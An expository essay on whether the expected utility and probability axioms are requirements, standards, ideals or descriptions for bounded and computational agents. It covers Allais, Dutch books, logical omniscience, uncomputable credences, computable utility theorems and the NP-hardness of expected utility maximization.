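# Expected utility axioms as norms or idealizations for bounded artificial agents

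## The axioms and four ways of reading them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. On this account, a rational agent chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value to the agent, weighted by probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the rule exactly when they meet a short list of conditions, called the expected utility axioms.

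Together with the axioms of probability, which govern beliefs, these conditions describe an agent without limits. Its preferences cover every pair of options and never conflict, and it believes every truth of logic and mathematics immediately. People and computers are bounded agents. They have finite time, memory and computing power, so they cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists therefore disagree about how the axioms relate to bounded agents. Some hold that these agents are still required to satisfy the axioms, some treat the axioms as an ideal to approach, and some use them only to describe an agent's behaviour from outside.

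### Preference, lottery, utility

An agent weakly prefers B to A, written A ≼ B, when it considers B at least as good as A. It strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B, when A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. A lottery is an option that yields each of several prizes with a stated probability. The notation {pA, (1−p)B} stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and a prize may itself be a lottery. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

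EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Often an agent is not given probabilities and has to use its own credences, its degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Expected utility theory therefore requires the spacing between utilities to be meaningful, as well as their order.

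Preferences over lotteries determine how far apart outcomes are on the utility scale. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75; if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to explain that the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and that fixing them determines the remaining utilities.

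### The four axioms

For all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the option in between.
- Independence: for any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

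(Independence has to run in both directions. An agent that cares only whether it is certain to get the best outcome, and is indifferent among all other lotteries, satisfies the left-to-right half and still does not maximize expected utility.)

None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. Completeness looks easy to satisfy when comparing investment portfolios, but much harder when choosing between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty. In the second case, an agent may have a preferential gap, meaning that it prefers neither option and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. If the agent were indifferent, the slight improvement would decide the choice. For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness holds automatically, since an agent always ends up choosing something. It does not hold automatically for those who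 think of preference as a judgment, and many of them hold that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent actually makes. A common compromise, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent may leave gaps as long as it could fill them without violating the other axioms.

Continuity implies that nothing is infinitely bad. However terrible an outcome is, an agent that satisfies the axiom will accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people deny that they would risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

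Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version below, an organizer draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 to L4, because there is no sure thing to give up. But L1 and L2 have the same entry in the last column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, L1 is the same as L3, and L2 is the same as L4. Independence therefore rules out this pair of preferences, and no assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts reproduces it.

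The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable by the agent's preferences but together leave it worse off by those preferences. Suppose an agent with the cycle A ≺ B ≺ C ≺ A holds A. It trades A for B, then B for C, and then gives up C and a small fee to get A back. It now has what it started with, minus the fee, and a trader can run the cycle again. The argument assumes that the agent takes each trade it favours as it comes, and that the A at the end is the same option as the A at the start. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes a worry about the second assumption. If "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different outcomes, the cycle disappears, and an agent could excuse any violation this way. John Broome's remedy is to supplement the four axioms with a rule about which differences a rational agent may care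 about.

### What a representation theorem proves

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that, for any lotteries A and B, A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as in a casino. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences. Savage's agent ranks acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. The agent counts rain as more likely than snow if it would rather stake a good prize on rain than on snow. Savage proved that preferences satisfying six axioms determine exactly one probability function, and a utility function, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability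 function plausibly represents the agent's credences. The theorem requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including one that brings total bliss to everybody even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, theorems like these need two further premises to show that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. The first is that the axioms are conditions of rationality, which the Allais case already puts in doubt. The second is that an agent whose preferences fit the formula really has the credences and utilities that the formula assigns to it. The theorems do not establish this, because the same preferences also fit other models, in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not maximize expected utility.

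Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that obeying the axioms is equivalent to having preferences that maximize the expectation of some utility function, which is different from maximizing a utility function one already has. A program can therefore satisfy the axioms while consistently preferring the wrong things.

### Credences and logical truths

The theory's demand for unlimited reasoning is plainest in the probability axioms. Credences satisfy these axioms when no credence is negative, every logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that at least one of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of their credences. An agent with such credences is logically omniscient, since it is certain of every logical truth and has equal credence in logically equivalent statements. The equal credences follow from the axioms. If A and B are equivalent, then A and not-B are incompatible and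 "A or not-B" is a logical truth, so the credences in A and not-B add up to 1. The credences in B and not-B also add up to 1, so A and B must have the same credence.

In Wolfgang Schwarz's *Bounded Rationality*, someone offers £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that almost everyone accepts, and saying it aloud is easy. An agent that satisfied the axioms would be certain of the answer and collect the money. In a 1967 remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Savage noted that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that the theory could not be changed to account for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox, but he could not prove it.

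One traditional argument that credences should obey these axioms uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. A bet that pays $1 if it rains is worth $0.60 to this agent, and so is a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. The agent buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. The general theorem is that a Dutch book exists against any credences that violate the axioms. Its converse, which two authors proved independently in 1955, is that none exists against credences that obey them.

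What the loss proves is less obvious. The agent can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who bought both bets from it for $1.20 would give it a sure gain of $0.20. With logical truths, the loss may be sure even if no one can foresee it. An agent with credence 0.9 that 181 × 457 = 82,717 should be willing to sell, for $0.90, a bet that pays $1 if the equation holds, and it will lose $0.10. But only a bookmaker who has done the multiplication knows which side to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes, after listing many such objections, that the argument does show a defect in how the agent evaluates its options, given idealized links between credences and bets. This seems right for the rain case, where the agent values at $1.20 a pair of bets that is certain to return $1. Whether the defect is a failure of rationality in an agent that could not have done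 the mathematics depends on what one takes the axioms to be for.

### Requirement, standard, ideal, description

On the first reading, the axioms are requirements, and an agent that breaks one is doing something it ought not to do. The classic objection is that "ought" implies "can". *Resource Bounded Agents*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Abe, who is pinned under a ten-ton truck, and Beth, who is standing nearby. Beth cannot lift the truck, so it is not true that she ought to, though perhaps she ought to phone for help. Likewise, if no finite machine can be certain of every logical truth, it is not true that a finite machine ought to be. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated the scale of the problem with a truth table for 140 independent beliefs. The table has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and a very fast supercomputer would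 need 20 billion years to check the beliefs for consistency this way.

Part of this objection misunderstands the theory, which specifies which acts are rational but leaves open how an agent arrives at them. The agent therefore need not calculate expected utilities. Schwarz notes that if calculation takes time or effort, simply turning left or simply turning right will generally have higher expected utility than stopping to work out which is better. A fielder who keeps the ball at a steady angle catches it without computing a trajectory. But this reply only works where a simple method finds the best act, and there is no such method for factoring 82,717 in ten seconds.

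The standard reply concedes more. On this second reading, the axioms are a standard for judging an agent's preferences and credences, not necessarily instructions, so an agent can fall short of them even if it could not have done better. The epistemologists Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that "some standards are met only by going beyond normal human limits". In one of their cases, a person's evidence supports a belief that the person is unable to form. We could imagine a mother who cannot bring herself to weigh the evidence of her son's guilt. Her evidence still justifies the belief that he is guilty. Their other cases, a top grade that most students cannot reach and a standard of art that ordinary people cannot meet, are weaker because some people can meet those standards. It is also unclear that a point about belief carries over to action, the subject of the axioms of preference.

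Still, the distinction between judging and instructing is sound. Thoma observes that expected utility theory could be a good theory of which acts are rational but a bad guide to making decisions, if agents estimate expected utilities poorly and do better with simple rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct for children and adults alike, but nobody would use the axioms to teach either group to add. However, if every possible machine fails the standard, judging machines by whether they meet it doesn't help us choose between them.

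A third reading, which treats the axioms as an ideal to approximate, is meant to fix that. Better agents come closer to the ideal, much as a reflective adult checks more beliefs for consistency than a small child does. Defenders of this view compare the ideal to physics models that leave out friction. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists later add friction back and regard the result as an improvement, whereas many philosophers treat the ideal agent as needing no such correction. The view also needs a measure of distance from the ideal, which statisticians have since supplied for credences, and a reason to think that closer is better. Closer is not automatically better for an agent that knows a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. The axioms require a credence of 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that picks one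 of these blindly might be exactly right, but a credence of 0.5 reflects its evidence far better.

Finally, one can read the axioms as a description of how agents choose. Economists use them to predict what consumers and investors will do, and philosophers since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have used them to infer what an agent believes and wants from what it chooses. "Ought implies can" does not apply to this reading, because a description is not a requirement. On the popular "as-if" version, the utility function only summarizes an agent's choices, however the agent made them. The Allais choices are evidence that the description is often false, at least for people. Defenders of the axioms as norms have generally considered such findings irrelevant, on the ground that people's mistakes do not change what is rational. Shafer (1986) disagreed in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that Savage's case for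 the axioms as norms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so evidence about how agents actually choose also bears on the norm.

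## Limits of computability on beliefs and preferences

The objection that "ought" implies "can" is strongest where no machine could comply, however fast. A person can't find the factors of 82,717 in ten seconds, but a computer can, and given enough time it can find any digit of π. If every logical truth could be worked out this way, a machine could satisfy the probability axioms just by being fast enough. But Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that for some families of questions, no program answers every question correctly, whatever its speed and memory. A function is computable if some program works out its value for every input in finite time, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. Practical limits on time restrict real machines further.

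### Savage's digit and Hacking's answer

Savage (1967), discussing a bet on a remote digit of π, noted that his postulates require an agent's choices to reflect everything that follows logically from its knowledge. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Let D be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The probability axioms require that if A implies B, the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A. If D is true, it is a truth of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the agent must be at least as sure of D as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If D is false, the same argument applies to not-D. Either way, the axioms forbid a credence of 1/10 in D, which is the sensible credence for someone who has not computed the digit.

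The philosopher Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, replied that Savage's problem about π is entirely general. He proposed that coherence should depend on what the agent has worked out, so that an agent must give credence 1 to a logical truth only if it knows that the statement is a logical truth. Someone filling in a truth table can then become more confident with each row that comes out true, and certain after the last row.

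On Hacking's view, the Dutch book argument never supported more than this. The agent with conflicting credences about rain can see from its own beliefs that it will lose, but the agent that is unsure of an arithmetic product cannot. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent would have to be logically omniscient to be protected against every bookmaker who knows more mathematics than it does.

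The examples of digits and products are a reason to hold an agent with limited time to a weaker standard. They don't settle whether an agent with unlimited time could satisfy the original axioms, because a program can compute digits and products. Such an agent first runs into difficulty with statements about infinitely many numbers at once.

### No formula picks out the truths of arithmetic

The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication, powers and "less than", together with "not", "and", "for every number" and "there is a number". It can express, for example, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Following Gödel, logicians give each sentence a code number, so that formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. A formula defines a set of sentences if it is true of exactly their code numbers. Formulas can define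 every set that a program can recognize and many that no program can, so a set that no formula defines is far from computable.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths. Suppose that some formula True(x) held of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. Gödel's methods would then give a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of the code number of L". If L is true, then True holds of its code number, so L is false. If L is false, then True does not hold of its code number, so L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so no such formula exists.

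Now take a probability function P that gives credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic. It gives credence 0 to every falsehood, because the negation of a falsehood is a truth. Suppose that arithmetic could define P, in the sense that some definable function g(φ, n) supplies, for every sentence φ and every n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ). Then arithmetic could also define the set

T = {φ : |1 − g(φ, n)| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ for every n},

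which contains exactly the sentences with credence 1. But those are the true sentences, and Tarski's theorem excludes a definition of them. So P is not definable, and no program can compute it.

### Trading truth for proof

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) works out how much the requirements must be weakened to escape these limits. The paper starts from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in the 1950s on any formal theory of learning from evidence. The theory's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which takes at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible enough to serve as the design for a "learning machine".

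The best-known attempt to meet both demands is a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. They add empirical terms to arithmetic, so that one can say that the fiftieth observed swan is white, and impose three conditions:

- Every sentence that holds in all the models considered has credence 1. All of these models contain the ordinary natural numbers and nothing else, and differ only in the empirical facts.
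- Credences in incompatible sentences add up.
- The credence that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the first n numbers has it. Logicians call this the Gaifman condition.

Tarski's theorem applies directly to this framework, as Gaifman and Snir knew. To avoid the problem, they counted a probability function as definable if arithmetic can define its values for the empirical sentences that don't contain "every" or "some", since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, since the sentences that remain contain no arithmetic beyond the names of the numbers.

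Dropping just one of the three conditions doesn't help either, because they are not independent. If every individual in every model has a name, then "something is F" means "1 is F, or 2 is F, or 3 is F, and so on", and the Gaifman condition follows. The Gaifman condition also causes the failure by itself. Suppose we allow models with extra, unnamed numbers and require certainty only about what holds in all models of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The claim that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes then has credence 1 if it is true, because a finite check proves it. If it is false, a finite check refutes each instance, so every finite "or" of instances has credence 0. By the Gaifman condition, the claim then has credence 0 too, whether or not anyone can prove its negation. Repeating this step for sentences with more layers of "every" and "some"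 gives every sentence of arithmetic a credence equal to its truth value.

The problem arises from assuming that a general claim amounts to the conjunction of its instances. The assumption is natural, since saying that all swans are white seems to be saying that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. The problem is less severe without it. Mercier and colleagues require credence 1 only for sentences that Peano arithmetic proves, and additivity only for pairs of sentences that it proves incompatible. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes some sentences, so the agent may be uncertain about those.

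Credences of this kind are definable in arithmetic. The construction starts with everything Peano arithmetic proves and goes through a list of all sentences, adding each one unless its negation already follows from the collection, in which case it adds the negation. Sentences in the final collection get credence 1, and the rest get 0. Evidence could not change such all-or-nothing credences, so a second stage runs the process from several different sets of empirical assumptions and takes a weighted average of the results.

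No program can carry out this recipe, because no program can always determine whether a negation "already follows". A program can only produce guesses that eventually settle on the right number, and it can never determine whether they have settled, how far off the current guess is, or even whether that guess is too high or too low. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. There is no such rate here, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile".

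They also prove that no program can compute credences that meet the provability conditions. Suppose one could. A second program could then go through all sentences in order and pick either the sentence or its negation, always keeping the credence in the conjunction of its picks above zero. At least one of the two qualifies each time, and a close enough approximation will identify one that does. The picks never contradict Peano arithmetic, since anything it refutes has credence 0. The second program would therefore decide every sentence of arithmetic consistently with the axioms, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Approximating the credences only from below does not help, because the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other.

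The result concerns agents with credences in every sentence of arithmetic. For any finite list of sentences, a program can look up the right credences in a table, although someone has to find the right table. The result therefore does not affect a scheduling system that considers a few thousand statements, but it does affect a system that must have a credence for any mathematical statement it is given. For such a system, reading the axioms as requirements conflicts with "ought implies can" in its strictest form. Those who treat the axioms as an ideal can still say that a machine approaches it, but the machine will not be able to determine how close it has come. A familiar example in AI theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) notes that AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments but is itself uncomputable.

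### Utilities that a program can compute

Computability limits preferences less than beliefs, but it still limits them. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 because the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. The classical proof shows that exactly one such probability exists for every option between the best and the worst, but it gives no method for finding it. With finitely many outcomes, one can still write down a utility function. However, economists often work with infinitely many outcomes, such as all amounts of money, and to predict choices they need a function they can calculate with.

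Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives conditions under which a program can compute an agent's utility function. A lottery is simple if it has finitely many prizes from a fixed list, with fractions as probabilities. The agent's preferences must satisfy the usual axioms and be continuous, so that a strictly better lottery stays better under small enough changes. For every simple lottery, a program must also be able to list everything the agent ranks strictly above it and everything the agent ranks strictly below it. The agent then maximizes the expectation of a computable utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

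The proof uses only strict preferences, so it doesn't require determining whether the agent is indifferent. It assigns utility 0 to one simple lottery, R, and utility 1 to a better one, S. To find out whether another lottery has a utility below 0.7, a program looks for it among the lotteries strictly worse than {0.7S, 0.3R}. If its utility is below 0.7, the program eventually finds it there. Similar searches for more and more fractions, from above and below, give bounds on the utility that are as narrow as desired.

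Lopez-Wild proved the converse, that a computable utility function produces preferences of this kind, only for certain well-behaved sets of outcomes, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem also takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it doesn't conflict with the negative results about credences. Lopez-Wild leaves to later work the question of whether Savage's theorem, which derives credences along with utilities, has a computable version.

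Economists had found something similar for choices without risk. In *Computable Demand* (2000), Richter and Wong start from the premise that an agent cannot use a number or a preference that it cannot compute. In a 1996 working paper, *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, which preceded their 1999 article *Computable Preference and Utility*, they proved that every computable preference over bundles of goods has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function represents a computable preference. "Computable" again refers to strict preference. They had to replace the standard construction of a utility function because it relies on indifference, which is in general not computable.

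A computable utility function does not guarantee a computable best choice. Richter and Wong cite cases in which no bundle with computable quantities is the best one the consumer can afford. They show that a computable best bundle does exist if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two, a common assumption about consumers.

Computability also excludes some utility functions that look simple. In an example from *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an agent gets 10 units of utility for pushing a button at any time. Suppose it gets nothing if it never pushes the button. A program that evaluates an endless history can read only finitely many days of it before answering. If the agent hasn't pushed the button in those days, it might still do so later, so the program cannot determine whether the utility is 0 or 10.

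### Why a program cannot confirm a tie

A real number is computable if some program produces, for every n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. If two such numbers differ, close enough approximations will show it. If they are equal, approximations alone can't confirm it, because the numbers might still differ by an amount too small to have been detected.

No program can decide whether any two computable real numbers are equal. For any program M, let x be 2⁻ᵏ if M halts at step k, and 0 if M never halts. The number x is computable because we can approximate it to within 2⁻ⁿ by running M for n steps and answering 2⁻ᵏ if it has halted at step k, and 0 otherwise. But x equals 0 exactly when M runs forever. A general test of equality would therefore decide which programs halt, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

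An agent that compares options by computable utilities can thus discover any strict preference it has, but cannot always confirm that it is indifferent. Completeness guarantees that one of any two options is at least as good as the other, but no program can always name such an option, even if it need not say whether the two are tied. Let option A have utility 0. Given a program M, let option B have utility 2⁻ᵏ if M halts at step k with output 0, −2⁻ᵏ if M halts at step k with output 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program J, given M, always named an option at least as good as the other. Let M be a program that runs J on M's own code and outputs 1 if J names B, and 0 if J names A. J then names the worse option in either case, because B's utility is negative if J names B and positive if J names A.

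Such an agent's utilities rank its options completely, because of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. But if preferences are the judgments an agent can actually reach, some are missing. These missing judgments differ from preferential gaps, because when two options have exactly the same utility, any slight improvement to one makes it strictly better, and the agent can find that out.

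Designers can avoid the problem in practice by restricting the agent's utilities and lotteries or by risking violations of the axioms. If all utilities and probabilities are rational numbers and each lottery has finitely many prizes, the agent can compare any two lotteries with exact arithmetic and satisfy every axiom. Rounding makes other comparisons possible too, but it can break independence. For example, an agent that rounds expected utilities to whole numbers prefers an outcome worth 1 to one worth 0, yet it is indifferent between a 10% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second when it gets nothing otherwise. Treating small differences as ties breaks transitivity instead, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

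### Impossible states, or fewer statements

The literature offers two main ways to accommodate these limits on credences. One keeps the probability calculus and enlarges the set of states to include some in which a mathematical falsehood holds, such as 181 × 457 = 82,719. The agent can then have a credence of 0.9 in the correct product by dividing its belief among states in the ordinary way, and it can calculate expected utilities as before.

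Counting any set of sentences as a state gives up the link between probability and logic. There are then states in which A is true and B is true but "A and B" is false, and what the agent learns about A and B need not affect its credence in the conjunction. Mercier and colleagues, who mention impossible states as a way forward, say that there would be no reason to use a logical language if credences did not have to respect any inferences. As a compromise, they suggest that an agent that has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, must be certain of B. This condition is weak only as long as the agent has not learned all the axioms. If the agent is certain of every axiom of logic and arithmetic, it can follow each proof line by line, and the condition makes it certain of every theorem.

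Adding impossible states also does not prevent the loss in the Dutch book. The agent that sells the bet on 181 × 457 for $0.90 still loses $0.10 in every possible state. The loss no longer looks certain only because the agent counts an impossible state in which it wins. For Savage's theorem to apply, the agent must also rank acts by their outcomes in impossible states as well as possible ones, and it is often unclear what those outcomes would be.

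Hacking's way is to apply the axioms only to statements the agent has considered and connections it has established. This fits how people reason, and a program can comply, since at any time it has considered only finitely many statements. But the fewer connections an agent has established, the less the axioms demand of it, so an agent that never thinks complies most easily. The restriction is also silent about what to believe before a proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to give about 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, and nothing in Hacking's rule favours that over 60%. (Their own proposal, logical induction, is a computable process that revises its credences so that no efficient betting strategy can profit from them without limit.)

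One could tighten the constraints on credences with a condition like Jeffrey's for preferences, requiring that they be extendable to all statements without breaking the axioms. But a credence of 0.9 in a true statement about a product has no such extension, so the original problem returns. For preferences, a different problem is that the restriction can leave the utility scale undetermined, because that scale comes from comparisons with lotteries. If a traveller has never compared Bangkok with any mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam, we know only how the traveller ranks the three cities, and any utility between those of Amsterdam and Cardiff fits Bangkok equally well.

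## When maximizing expected utility takes too long

An agent that can compare any two lotteries exactly may still lack the time to find the best one. Suppose a buyer has to make 300 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions fit on a few pages, but there are 2³⁰⁰ ways to make them, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for any computer to check. A cleverer program might find the best combination without checking them all, but whether one exists depends on the buyer's utility function.

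### Polynomial time and NP-hard problems

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, give the example of packing a knapsack from ten items, each with a value and a weight, when the total weight must not exceed 265. A natural method is to pack the items in descending order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. This gives a total value of 322 and leaves 42 units of capacity unused, because the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best selection has three items, which together weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Ten items have only 1,024 subsets, so a computer can check them all, but each additional item doubles the number of subsets.

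A problem is tractable if some program solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the instance's description. If the time grows with the cube of the length, for example, doubling the length multiplies the time by about eight. This standard is generous, since it also counts a problem as tractable if the time grows with the hundredth power of the length.

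The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a selection worth at least 375?" is in NP, because a program can quickly add up the values and weights of a proposed selection. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the best selection for a knapsack is NP-hard.

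Results about intractable choices rest on unproved assumptions. No polynomial-time program is known for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved that none exists. In a 2018 poll, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that P and NP differ. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). P versus NP itself remains open, as The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reported at the end of that month.

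### Many decisions at once

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) works out what these assumptions imply for the expected utility axioms. (Camara's homepage lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.) An outcome in the model is a list of amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each between 0 and 1, such as an investor's income from n assets or a shopper's quantities of n goods. For each asset or good, the agent picks one of a few lotteries, and lotteries for different assets may depend on the same random event. The menu lists the options for each decision separately, so its length grows in proportion to n, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

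A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, reads this description and outputs a choice. Its choices are consistent with the axioms if they maximize the expectation of some continuous utility function on every menu. They are tractable if the machine always finishes in polynomial time. Both conditions concern the agent's choices across all menus. For any single menu, tractability doesn't rule out any choice, because a program could store the best answer in advance.

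Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric agents, which don't care if two of the amounts change places. An investor is plausibly symmetric, since a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. If P ≠ NP, a symmetric agent whose choices are tractable and consistent with the axioms must have an additively separable utility function:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

An agent with an additively separable utility function loses nothing by making each decision in isolation, a habit that economists call narrow choice bracketing and have often observed in experiments. If the function is also easy to calculate, a program can maximize expected utility on menus with many parts in polynomial time.

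The restriction is severe because it requires an investor who cares only about total income to be indifferent to risk. Such an investor has a utility function of the form f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is additively separable only if f is a straight line. A risk-averse investor can easily calculate the utility of any given total, but cannot maximize expected utility on all such menus in polynomial time.

### Turning a logic problem into a menu

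Camara proves the theorem by showing that the agent's choice from the right menu would solve a known hard problem. The simplest case is the utility function max(x₁, …, xₙ), which suits someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. The hard problem is MAX 2-SAT, which is NP-hard. It has variables that can each be true or false, and clauses that each join two conditions with "or". The task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

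Take three variables and the clauses "v₁ or v₂", "not-v₁ or v₃" and "not-v₂ or not-v₃". For each variable, the agent chooses between a "true" option and a "false" option. A random draw then selects one of the three clauses, and each option pays 1 if it satisfies that clause and 0 otherwise.

| Option | v₁ or v₂ | not-v₁ or v₃ | not-v₂ or not-v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
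| v₂ true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ false | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v₃ true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₃ false | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the highest payoff counts, so the agent gets utility 1 whenever at least one of its three options satisfies the selected clause. Its expected utility is therefore the fraction of clauses that its choices satisfy. Choosing "true" three times satisfies two clauses and gives 2/3, while choosing "true", "false", "true" satisfies all three and gives 1. The construction works for any number of variables and clauses, and writing out the menu takes only polynomial time. A program that always maximized this expected utility would solve MAX 2-SAT, so no such program can run in polynomial time if P ≠ NP.

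The table also shows a problem with bracketing. Every option yields 1 with probability 1/3, so an agent that considers one decision at a time has no reason to prefer one over another.

Other utility functions need different payoffs. If utility is the square of the total, a clause that two options satisfy would count for 4, and a clause that only one satisfies would count for 1. Camara corrects this by splitting each clause's share of the probability into three parts and setting some payoffs to about √(2/3), so that all satisfied clauses count equally. The full proof covers every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

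### How many connections an agent can handle

A shopper's preferences are not symmetric, because petrol and snow boots are not interchangeable. Without symmetry, an agent can take some connections between decisions into account. In one of Camara's examples, a person chooses where to live and how much to buy of various products. The value of snow boots depends on the city, but once the city is fixed, the products don't affect one another's value. The person can therefore work out the best amount of each product for every city and then compare the cities. With 20 decisions of ten options each, this means evaluating 1,900 pairs of a city and a product amount instead of 10²⁰ combinations. In the general method, which Camara calls dynamic choice bracketing, the agent takes the decisions in order and plans each one as a function of a few decisions that are still open.

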